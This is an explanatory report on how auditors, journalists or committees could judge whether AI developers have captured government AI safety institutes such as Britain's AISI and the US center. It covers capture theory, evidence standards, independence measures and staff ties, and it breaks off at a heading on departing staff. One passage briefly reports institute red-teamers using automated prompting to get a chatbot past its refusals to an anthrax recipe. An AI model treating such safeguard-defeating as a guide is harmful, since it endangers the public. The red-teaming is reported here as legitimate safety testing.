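# How an Outside Reviewer Could Tell Whether AI Developers Have Captured a Government AI Safety Institute

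## What are AI safety institutes, and what would it mean for a developer to capture one?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. It usually has no power to regulate the companies that make the models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan founded a third in February 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain.

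The institutes mostly test the work of frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments did not want to rely on these companies' word about their own products. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Yet the institutes need the companies' consent to see a model before the public does, they recruit from the companies, and they do research with them. These ties raise the worry that developers might come to steer the bodies that test them. Political scientists and economists call this kind of influence capture.

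### The British and American institutes

Sunak's decision followed a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street where Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. So the heads of three companies whose models the institute would test had a part in its creation. This doesn't prove anything improper, but it does suggest that the industry was not simply fighting off scrutiny.

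The UK institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers told Parliament that its team would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The research group AI Now, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* (2025), interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security. AISI refers to the institute under both names.

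AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's government broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's website still named the old department at the end of November. Within the Cabinet Office, AISI is part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses an AI Taskforce whose job is to spread the use of AI. The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

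AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). It also has policy and operations staff, so the New York Times' May 2026 figure of roughly 100 employees in all is probably a little low. Its budget is £66 million a year. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director earlier in the year. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chairs the institute. Jade Leung, who once led a team at OpenAI, stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

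The Commerce Department set up the American counterpart as the US AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and renamed it again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report uses "the US center" for the organization under all three names. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency.

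The center's mandate leans openly towards industry. When NIST (2025) announced the first reorganisation, it called the center industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government, and the phrase is still in the current mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Under this mandate, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for national security risks and assesses the systems of foreign rivals. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".

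The center is far smaller than AISI. Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen in October 2024, and people have left since. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 one director lasted only days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a Commerce official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start. In early November the center still had no permanent leader.

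The US agency may end up part of the Commerce Department in little more than name. The administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

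Neither body is a regulator, and neither can itself demand a model, hold up a release or fine anyone. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can require the makers of general-purpose models to hand over information, demand access to a model for evaluation, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use those powers, a year after the model makers' duties began.

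### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI can evaluate a model before release only if the company grants pre-release access, meaning use of the model before the public gets it, and AISI has no legal power to compel this. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. Control over access gives a company a way to influence the institute. It can refuse access, grant it too late for a thorough test, hand over a version that differs from the one it will sell, or let the institute understand that next year's access depends on how it treats the company this year. Other parties can also block access. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed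 before access resumed.

Next, the institute's staff try to make the model do harm. The New York Times watched four AISI experts work on a chatbot that at first refused to help with anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a recipe for making the weapon at home. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Other tests measure what a model can do when there are no safeguards to defeat. In one, AISI gave models a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

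A company has less control over this stage because its staff do not run the tests, but it does influence what the testers know. According to the New York Times, the AI Security Institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train and build the top models. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Either way, the testers learn only what a developer chooses to tell them about how it made a model, and that knowledge shapes which weaknesses they look for. The choice of subject matters at least as much. An institute that spends its year on bioweapons has less time to test, say, whether a model would deceive its own developer, and a company may care which of the two comes first.

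Then the findings go to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), told the New York Times. This is the right order for a security flaw, because publishing it before it is fixed helps attackers. But it also lets the developer see the results while the institute can still change them. The company may say that a test was unfair, that a patch has made the result obsolete, or that one paragraph would reveal a trade secret. Any of these may be true. A reader of the final report cannot tell whether the institute corrected a mistake or gave in to the company, because the text looks the same either way.

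The findings also go to government. AISI informs policymakers, works with the national security agencies, and can write directly to the prime minister. Ministers may also hear from the companies about the same model, as Sunak did in 2023, and a developer that dislikes a finding can take its case directly to them. In the US, where the center is close to the White House, some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

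Last, some of the findings become public. AISI published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies. The US center publishes less than it used to. The Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research, although NIST's list of the center's publications includes a few entries since August, one of them about a Chinese model. There is often a good reason for secrecy. Publishing the anthrax recipe would be dangerous, and the New York Times withheld the chatbot's name. But the same secrecy would also hide a finding that an institute held back to spare a company embarrassment.

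### What capture would mean

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it to their own benefit. The state can hand out subsidies, keep out competitors and fix prices, so firms have good reason to seek control of it, and they can offer politicians votes and money in return. The public loses because each citizen's loss is too small to be worth finding out about, while each firm's gain is large.

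Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) separates a narrow sense of capture, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency meant to control it, from a broad one, in which special interests influence state action of any kind. Only the broad sense fits AI safety institutes, which have no subsidies or licences to give. The review also discusses a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole that suits a testing body well. In the model, a legislature cannot see a firm's true costs and employs an agency that sometimes discovers them. The agency can report what it found or claim that it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence. The firm profits from the legislature's ignorance and will pay the agency up to the amount of that profit to stay silent. The legislature therefore gets honest reports only if it makes honesty worth at least as much to the agency as the firm's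 best offer.

The same model applies to an AI safety institute if ministers take the place of the legislature, the institute takes the place of the agency, and a dangerous ability takes the place of the hidden costs. It implies that a developer would want the institute to say nothing about the ability or, failing that, to report it mildly. A reassuring report helps to sell an AI model and weakens the case for legislation that would give an institute real powers. So capture of an institute means influence over what it tests, finds, publishes and tells ministers.

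*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, has the most useful definition. Adapted to bodies that do not regulate, it defines capture as an industry repeatedly turning the work of the public body that oversees it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. The turning has to be repeated because one lenient report on one model may be a mistake. The work also has to move away from the public interest, which often coincides with the industry's, since a developer also wants to know whether strangers can trick its chatbot into teaching them to make anthrax. The interests diverge when a finding would delay a launch, embarrass a company or support a law. Finally, the industry has to cause the change. The US center's duty to resist foreign regulation suits American developers, but the government may have written that duty for its own reasons,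 so calling it capture would require evidence that companies procured it.

Capture can happen without a bribe or a bargain. In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators serve an industry while sincerely believing that they serve the public, because they have absorbed the industry's way of seeing things. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people whose status they look up to, and people in their social circle. This could easily apply to AISI, whose staff includes alumni of OpenAI and Google and is in regular contact with the companies' own safety researchers. Cultural capture leaves no payment to trace, and the captured person would deny it in good faith. It is also hard to tell apart from persuasion by a good argument, since company researchers know a great deal about their models and are often right.

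Ordinary cooperation can look much like capture from outside. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, gives companies time to fix the flaws it finds, and supports their safety decisions. Without this cooperation, it would see few models before release and understand them less well. Araujo and colleagues described the first institutes' relationship with industry as productively close, but noted the criticism that it might affect their impartiality. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests it is not captured, though such findings do little harm to a company that can quietly fix the gaps before launch. Cooperation becomes capture when the institute repeatedly gives up tests, findings or advice that the public needed, because a company wanted it to.

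An outside reviewer, such as an auditor, a parliamentary committee, a journalist or a foreign institute, can look for capture in five kinds of evidence: staff moves between institutes and companies, the terms of access to models, money, joint work, and findings that an institute softened or withheld.

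## What would count as evidence of capture?

A reviewer could find several of these kinds of evidence at an institute without showing that companies had captured it. Former OpenAI staff work at AISI and developers decide when AISI sees their models, but both would be true of an honest institute too. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss propose a standard of proof because, during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they saw many people call agencies captured with little solid evidence. They say anyone who claims capture should offer a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately pursued this shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

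### Applying the standard to a body that only tests and advises

Carpenter and Moss want the account of the public interest to be "defeasible", meaning that someone could argue against it and show it to be wrong. They don't choose between the usual candidates, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economists. In a ProMarket post, Carpenter suggested a more practical benchmark, the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. By that benchmark, an industry has captured an agency when it has pulled the agency away from the purpose of those laws.

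This benchmark suits the Food and Drug Administration better than an AI safety institute. Ministers set up AISI and the Commerce Department set up the US center, and a government can rewrite such mandates quickly. The US center's present mandate openly leans towards industry, so considerable deference to companies would count as fulfilling it.

Experts disagree about which public goals the regulation of general-purpose AI should serve. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, put this question to AI policy experts in 17 interviews and got 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. But a reviewer of a testing body can use a narrower standard than a theory of good AI policy. The institute should test for the most dangerous abilities, report its findings accurately, share all of them with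 ministers, and publish whatever would not help an attacker. Each of these requirements is meant to be open to dispute. A critic could argue, for example, that institutes should spend more time on everyday harms.

The shift is harder to see at an institute than at a regulator, which has a long public record of rules, inspections and fines. An institute's public record consists of reports, and AISI has been producing them for only about three years. To show a shift, a reviewer needs to compare a report with the institute's earlier work, its treatment of other companies, another institute's findings on the same model, or an earlier draft. Outsiders can often make the first three comparisons, but they rarely see drafts.

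The shift to expect is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. Stigler, by contrast, described firms that sought regulation. At an institute, corrosive capture would mean fewer tests, easier tests, later reports or milder wording. None of these breaks a rule, since no rule fixes how many tests an institute must run. An institute that favoured the companies from its first day would show no shift, which is a problem for judging AISI because the heads of three developers had a part in its creation.

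The industry's own part is the hardest to prove, and Carpenter and Moss say that people who claim capture very often don't address it. A motive is not enough, and neither is a benefit to the industry, which could have come from coincidence, a mistake, or a policy that also served the public. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that supervised the railroads would grow more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one possibly interested observer expected this to happen. An email in which an AI company's lobbyist called AISI friendly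 would likewise show only the lobbyist's opinion.

Companies comment on an institute's findings before publication, so their actions are easy to find. Their intent is harder to establish, because a self-serving objection may use the same words as a sincere one. Suppose that AISI's staff tone down a report because they fear losing access to the next model, although no company has threatened anything. The public loses as much as it would if there had been a threat, but Carpenter and Moss's definition seems not to cover this case unless the company set out to create the fear. Similarly, they count the cultural capture that Kwak described only if firms deliberately worked to change the intellectual climate for their own benefit.

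Hardly any case meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until Congress abolished it, probably comes closest. Donald Baker, a senior Justice Department official, told a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the people they were supposed to regulate, and that the board was no exception. Even so, Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of the airlines' intent and action "remains elusive".

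Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. A scholar can tolerate missed cases more easily than a parliamentary committee can, because the committee has to decide whether to rely on an institute's next report. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data.

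They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good an agency does, but the public is still better off with the agency than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the agency were abolished or replaced. An institute that dropped a few awkward tests but still caught most dangerous flaws would be weakly captured. One whose reassuring reports led ministers to trust unsafe models might be strongly captured, since without the reports ministers would at least know that they couldn't tell whether the models were safe.

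### Exposure signs and conduct signs

Exposure signs, such as staff ties, money or control over access to models, are evidence that a company has a way to influence an institute. Conduct signs, such as a softened finding, are evidence that the institute's behaviour changed in a company's favour.

Signs of exposure can't prove capture by themselves. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son that neighbours overheard a few days before the father was murdered. The police should question the son, but no court would convict him on the quarrel alone.

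By Bayes' rule, a sign multiplies the odds of capture by how often it occurs at captured institutes divided by how often it occurs at uncaptured ones. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that companies have captured an institute, which is odds of 1 to 4. Staff ties are common wherever governments need people who understand these models, so suppose they exist at every captured institute and at nine in ten uncaptured ones. Finding them raises the chance of capture only to about 22 per cent. Now suppose 40 per cent of captured institutes have withdrawn a sound finding after a company objected, but only 5 per cent of uncaptured ones have. Finding such a case raises the chance from 20 to 67 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but staff ties would be weaker evidence than the withdrawn finding under any plausible numbers.

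Signs of exposure are still worth collecting because they show a reviewer where to look. Their absence is informative too, since a company that had no former employees at an institute, gave it no money and had no control over its access to models would have few ways to bias its work.

Conduct signs can also mislead, because something other than a company may have caused the change. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter of the book, Carpenter writes that several generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions match the wishes of the industries they regulate, but few have shown that the pattern was capture. The agency may have been representing a legitimate interest or giving reasonable weight to some feature of the firms, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

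Governments can also cause changes at AI safety institutes that look like capture by developers. In September 2026, developers were keeping new models from AISI because the White House had asked them to wait. A reviewer who noticed only the sudden change would naturally have guessed that the companies were punishing AISI. Ministers were also behind AISI's turn towards security risks, though it may have suited some companies.

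A good sign of capture is one that outsiders can observe, that is more likely under capture than without it, and that is hard to disguise. Few signs meet all three conditions. A senior employee's move from a developer to an institute is easy to observe and hard to hide, but it also happens at honest institutes. A damaging paragraph cut between the draft and the final report would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders don't see the draft, and the institute can describe the cut as a correction. The time between a model's announcement and the institute's report is a better sign, because the dates are public and nobody can change them afterwards. AISI took six days to publish on Anthropic's Mythos, and if it regularly took months to publish another company's bad results, that would need explaining. The delay could still be innocent, since some flaws take longer to fix.

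Even for ordinary regulators, society has not settled on the "red flags" that identify capture, as Carpenter complained in the ProMarket post. He proposed that a US president set out clear criteria by executive order, since officials tend to respond when someone reviews their decisions against a known measure. That is a reasonable hope, but an institute could also use a published list to learn which appearances to keep up, so the list should favour signs that are hard to fake. Carpenter also doubted that there were enough qualified people to apply such criteria without bias, because government inspectors are busy and universities increasingly depend on corporate money. Universities' dependence may be worse in AI, where many academics rely on the companies for funding and computing power.

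### Independence on paper and in practice

Political scientists have tried to measure a related property, the independence of regulators. Fabrizio Gilardi built an index of formal independence, the independence an agency's founding laws give it. The items include how long the head's term lasts, whether ministers can dismiss the head, who can overturn the agency's decisions, where its budget comes from and who controls its staffing. Gilardi (2005) applied the index to regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports that scores ranged from 0 to 0.83. The median regulator scored below 0.3 in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Regulators of energy, telecoms and finance had more formal independence than those of food safety and the environment.

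AISI would probably score low, since the government could move it between departments in a single reorganisation. But a low score would mean that ministers can control it, not that OpenAI can. An arrangement that reduces one kind of control can even increase the other. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) uses a version of the index that gives an agency a higher mark for its funding if it lives on fees from the industry it regulates than if it lives on government grants. The item carries little weight, and it makes sense as a measure of freedom from politicians. A test for capture by industry should give the higher mark to the agency that lives on grants.

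Formal independence is also a poor guide to how agencies behave. Maggetti (2007) studied 16 Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. He looked at independence from both politicians and the regulated firms. To assess independence from the firms, he used indicators that included how often people moved between the agency and the industry, how often the two were in contact, whether the agency had an adequate budget, and how much outsiders influenced its regulation. His method was fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each case belongs to a category such as "independent in practice" and then checks whether belonging to one category goes with belonging to another.

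Gilardi and Maggetti plotted the 16 regulators' formal independence against their actual independence from politicians, and the formal scores accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong legal protection but seemed less independent in practice.

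Hanretty and Koop studied many more agencies, 87 in 17 countries, but with a cruder measure. They used the dates in office of 321 chief executives to calculate two rates. Turnover was 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive served. Political vulnerability was the share of changes of government followed within six months by a new chief executive. They put both rates on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the average from 1, so that a higher number meant more independence.

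The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, which is close to zero. When Hanretty and Koop controlled for the strength of the rule of law in each country, the number of political actors who could block a decision, and a few other factors, formal independence had a modest effect, but the rule of law mattered far more. They calculated that for Greece's financial regulator to become as independent of politicians as BaFin, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the agency the third-highest formal independence in the sample. Their positive result is therefore close to Maggetti's negative one. Good legal protections help a little, but a reviewer who reads only an institute's founding documents will learn little about its conduct.

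The US center would do very badly on turnover. Chris Fall's three months as director, taken alone, give a rate of 4 a year, and the highest rate among the 87 European agencies was 0.73. But turnover is evidence about the center's relations with politicians, and Hanretty and Koop say they did not measure independence from the regulated firms.

Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that independence from politicians and independence from industry trade off: "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters". An agency controlled by politicians should therefore be fairly free of industry influence. This makes industry capture of the US center, which works closely with the White House, less likely, but only if the White House and the developers want different things. If they want the same thing, a company can get its way through the politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti also found that the agencies most independent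 of industry were those heavily involved in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise and allies. An institute that often tests models jointly with foreign institutes may gain something similar.

Independence does not guarantee good work. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent both on paper and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but critics blamed its light-touch approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis. If an institute's reports seem too mild, the cause may be its own mistakes rather than capture.

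### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues did their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

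| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 | 88% |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 | 76% |
| Academic capture | Influence on researchers who then inform policy | 10 | 59% |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 | 53% |
| Status | Officials' deference to industry's expertise or prestige | 7 | 41% |
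| Media capture | Influence on press coverage that then shapes policy | 7 | 41% |

Although the experts had identified plenty of exposure, most did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. The shares also measure opinion, so the 88 per cent figure means that 15 of these interviews raised agenda-setting as important, not that companies set the agenda in 88 per cent of cases.

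A former congressional staffer said that companies "prefer to have fights in the . . . technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. This may be the most useful finding for a reviewer of institutes, because an AI safety institute works almost entirely on technical details. It has far more expertise than a congressional office, so it should lose fewer of these arguments, but it still knows less than a developer about how the developer made its model.

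In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing research and reporting and listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They then read 100 news articles and marked each passage that described one of the mechanisms. They used 25 of the articles to test the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to count how common the mechanisms were. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

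Birhane and colleagues use a much looser idea of capture than Carpenter and Moss do. A company can break copyright law without turning a public body away from its purpose. Most of the 27 mechanisms describe what companies do, and counting them cannot show that any policy changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to quantify how far capture occurs. News articles also contain only what reporters found out, so they would seldom mention a quiet disagreement between a developer and a testing team.

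Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can produce. A third group, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), looked for it in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of potential US rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their study is a good model because the result could have gone either way. But the method relies on comments that anyone can read, and developers respond to an institute's findings in private.

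None of the three studies measured capture at an AI safety institute. They did not compare an institute's drafts with its reports, count the tests it dropped, or check whether it treated one developer more gently than another. A reviewer can use them to decide which channels to examine, but not to estimate how often those channels change what an institute finds or publishes.

### Do people use the word too freely?

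Critics call almost any agency captured when something goes wrong, as commentators on the left and the right did after the financial crisis and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Some people would therefore say that looking for evidence of capture is misguided. Carpenter and Moss think the habit does harm, partly because accusers often want to abolish an agency instead of repairing it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations in AI, especially those from companies that stand to gain by them, and warn that premature charges can be confusing or counterproductive. An institute is easier to close than an established regulator, so a careless accusation could help a developer that would prefer no testing.

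The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to use the word "capture" carefully. A reviewer can say that AISI depends on developers for early access, or that a report on one company came out months later than reports on others, without calling either one capture. Readers can check statements like these, and the institute can answer them. A reviewer should use the word only when there is evidence of a repeated shift and of a company's part in it.

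A definition of capture can also be too strict. In the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach called Carpenter and Moss's definition "exceptionally demanding" and noted their admission that probably no case satisfies it without controversy. If even the airline board falls short, an institute could always defend itself by saying that nobody had proved a company's intent. But nobody needs to prove capture to deal with a conflict of interest. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives without anyone showing that they would have been biased.

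## What does it show when staff come from AI companies or leave for them?

Staff ties are the easiest sign of exposure for an outsider to count, because people publish their own work histories. A former OpenAI researcher at an institute may hope to go back, may still own OpenAI shares, or may have absorbed the company's outlook, as in the cultural capture Kwak described. An employee who expects to leave for a company has a reason to please it.

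### Counting staff ties

A reviewer can measure the percentage of staff who came from frontier developers, the percentage of leavers who join one, the time between the two jobs, and the company stock that staff still hold. The reviewer can compile a list of names from AISI's website, which describes its leaders, and from its research papers, which name many of its technical staff. Profiles on professional networking sites show each person's employers and dates. Old copies of staff pages also help, since someone whose name disappears has probably left.

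The reviewer first has to decide which jobs count as ties to AI companies. A summer internship at Google DeepMind is a weaker tie than five years there, and a job on Google Maps is hardly a tie at all. One reasonable rule is to count any paid post of six months or more in AI work at a frontier developer. Reporting technical and senior staff separately also helps, because senior people decide what an institute tests and publishes.

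AISI's leaders show how much the definitions matter. The AI Security Institute names five on its website: Beaumont, from GCHQ; Hogarth, an investor; Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team; Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist; and Chris Summerfield, the research director. According to the website, Irving and Summerfield have "collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". Irving led teams at both companies, but the wording doesn't make clear whether Summerfield led a team at either. So two or three of the five had led teams at a developer, depending on how a reviewer reads "collectively". The list also went out of date within months, as Beaumont and Leung gave up those posts and Irving announced that he was leaving.

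Missing profiles are a bigger problem. Suppose an invented institute has 100 staff, 60 of them technical. The reviewer finds career histories for 50 of the technical staff and for 20 of the other 40:

| Staff | Number | Histories found | From a developer | Share of those found | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 33% | 50% |
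| Other | 40 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 21 | 30% | 21% | 51% |

The reviewer can calculate the lowest possible share by assuming that nobody with a missing history came from a developer, and the highest by assuming that all of them did. The obvious headline figure, 30 per cent, is too high even if histories are missing at random within each group, because technical staff are both easier to find and more likely to come from companies. Applying 40 per cent to all 60 technical staff and 5 per cent to all 40 others gives 24 people plus 2, or 26 per cent. The true share is probably lower still, because someone who came from an intelligence agency is less likely to keep a public profile than someone who came from Google. The ten missing technical staff therefore probably include a smaller share of company alumni than the fifty whom the reviewer found.

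The bias is worse for people who leave. Suppose 20 people left this institute over two years, and the reviewer can identify the new employers of 12, of whom 6 joined a developer. The share among those 12 is 50 per cent. However, people tend to announce a job at OpenAI, while someone who went back to a university or took a year off may not update an old profile. If none of the other 8 joined a developer, the true share is 30 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 70 per cent. The reviewer should report the whole range and note that the lower end is more likely. Small numbers also make the shares harder to interpret, since with ten senior staff, a single appointment moves the senior share by ten percentage points.

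Even if measured accurately, the share of AISI's leavers who join AI developers is hard to interpret without a comparison. Few employers hire people who know how to test advanced AI models, so a high share may reflect the job market more than the institute. A reviewer could compare AISI's leavers with researchers who left university AI groups in the same years.

Shareholdings are the hardest to count because they are mostly private. Britain has published declarations of interests for some outside appointees, including AISI's chair, but not for the institute's researchers. In the United States, senior officials file financial disclosure reports that anyone can request, and more junior staff file confidential ones.

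### Who came from the companies

The New York Times reported that AISI draws its staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some of them called a government "tour of duty". Someone who gives up $2 million a year for AISI's top salary takes a pay cut of about 90 per cent. People who do that probably care more about the work than the money, which is somewhat reassuring. But a tour of duty is temporary, and the company's offer may still be open when it ends.

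Irving has written more about this move than anyone else at AISI. He led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he thought safety research was progressing too slowly and that too few people did technical work close to policy. He believed that most people at AI companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. He had also been uncomfortable doing safety research that sped up AI progress. The piece was written for AISI's website to recruit staff, but someone who wanted to protect a former employer would probably not have written it this way.

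Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving admitted that he had joined with a mistaken belief. He had thought most of the safety research he cared about was better done inside the developers, because they had deeper access to the best models. He now thought there was far more room for independent research, and he attributed his earlier view to "AI lab blinders". He also thought groupthink helped to keep the companies' safety work within a narrow range of strategies. This suggests that people do carry a company's assumptions into an institute without noticing. Irving's assumption affected how much research he thought AISI should do itself, though he gave it up while working there. He was leaving for family reasons, to start a nonprofit research organisation, and planned to go on advising AISI.

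The main reason to hire from AI companies is knowledge. A person who has trained advanced models can guess where a new one's weaknesses are and can recognise a bad excuse. Hiring such people makes an institute depend less on what the companies choose to explain, though it adds personal ties. A ban would also shut out people who left a developer because they distrusted it. AISI also recruits from elsewhere. Davies, the red-team leader, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

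Hogarth's tie to the industry was financial, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives the terms on which he became chair. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent, published it and last updated it in February 2025. Hogarth had stakes in four companies within the taskforce's scope. He sold those in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, a British AI firm, although the department considered it out of scope. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had an interest, and to keep non-public information away from his outside businesses.

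The most important detail is that Hogarth sold his stakes at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth by the time of the sale, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. At that valuation, a stake worth £100,000 in early 2023 would be worth more than £20 million, before any dilution from new share issues. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the newspaper. The fixed price is good evidence that his old stake gave him no financial reason to favour Anthropic.

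Outsiders can't check all of Hogarth's interests, though. He declared other interests to the department's top civil servant, who judged them unrelated to AISI's work, and the published declaration does not name them. He also remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope, but the terms seem to allow him an indirect interest in such companies as a minority passive investor in a fund.

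### Who left for the companies

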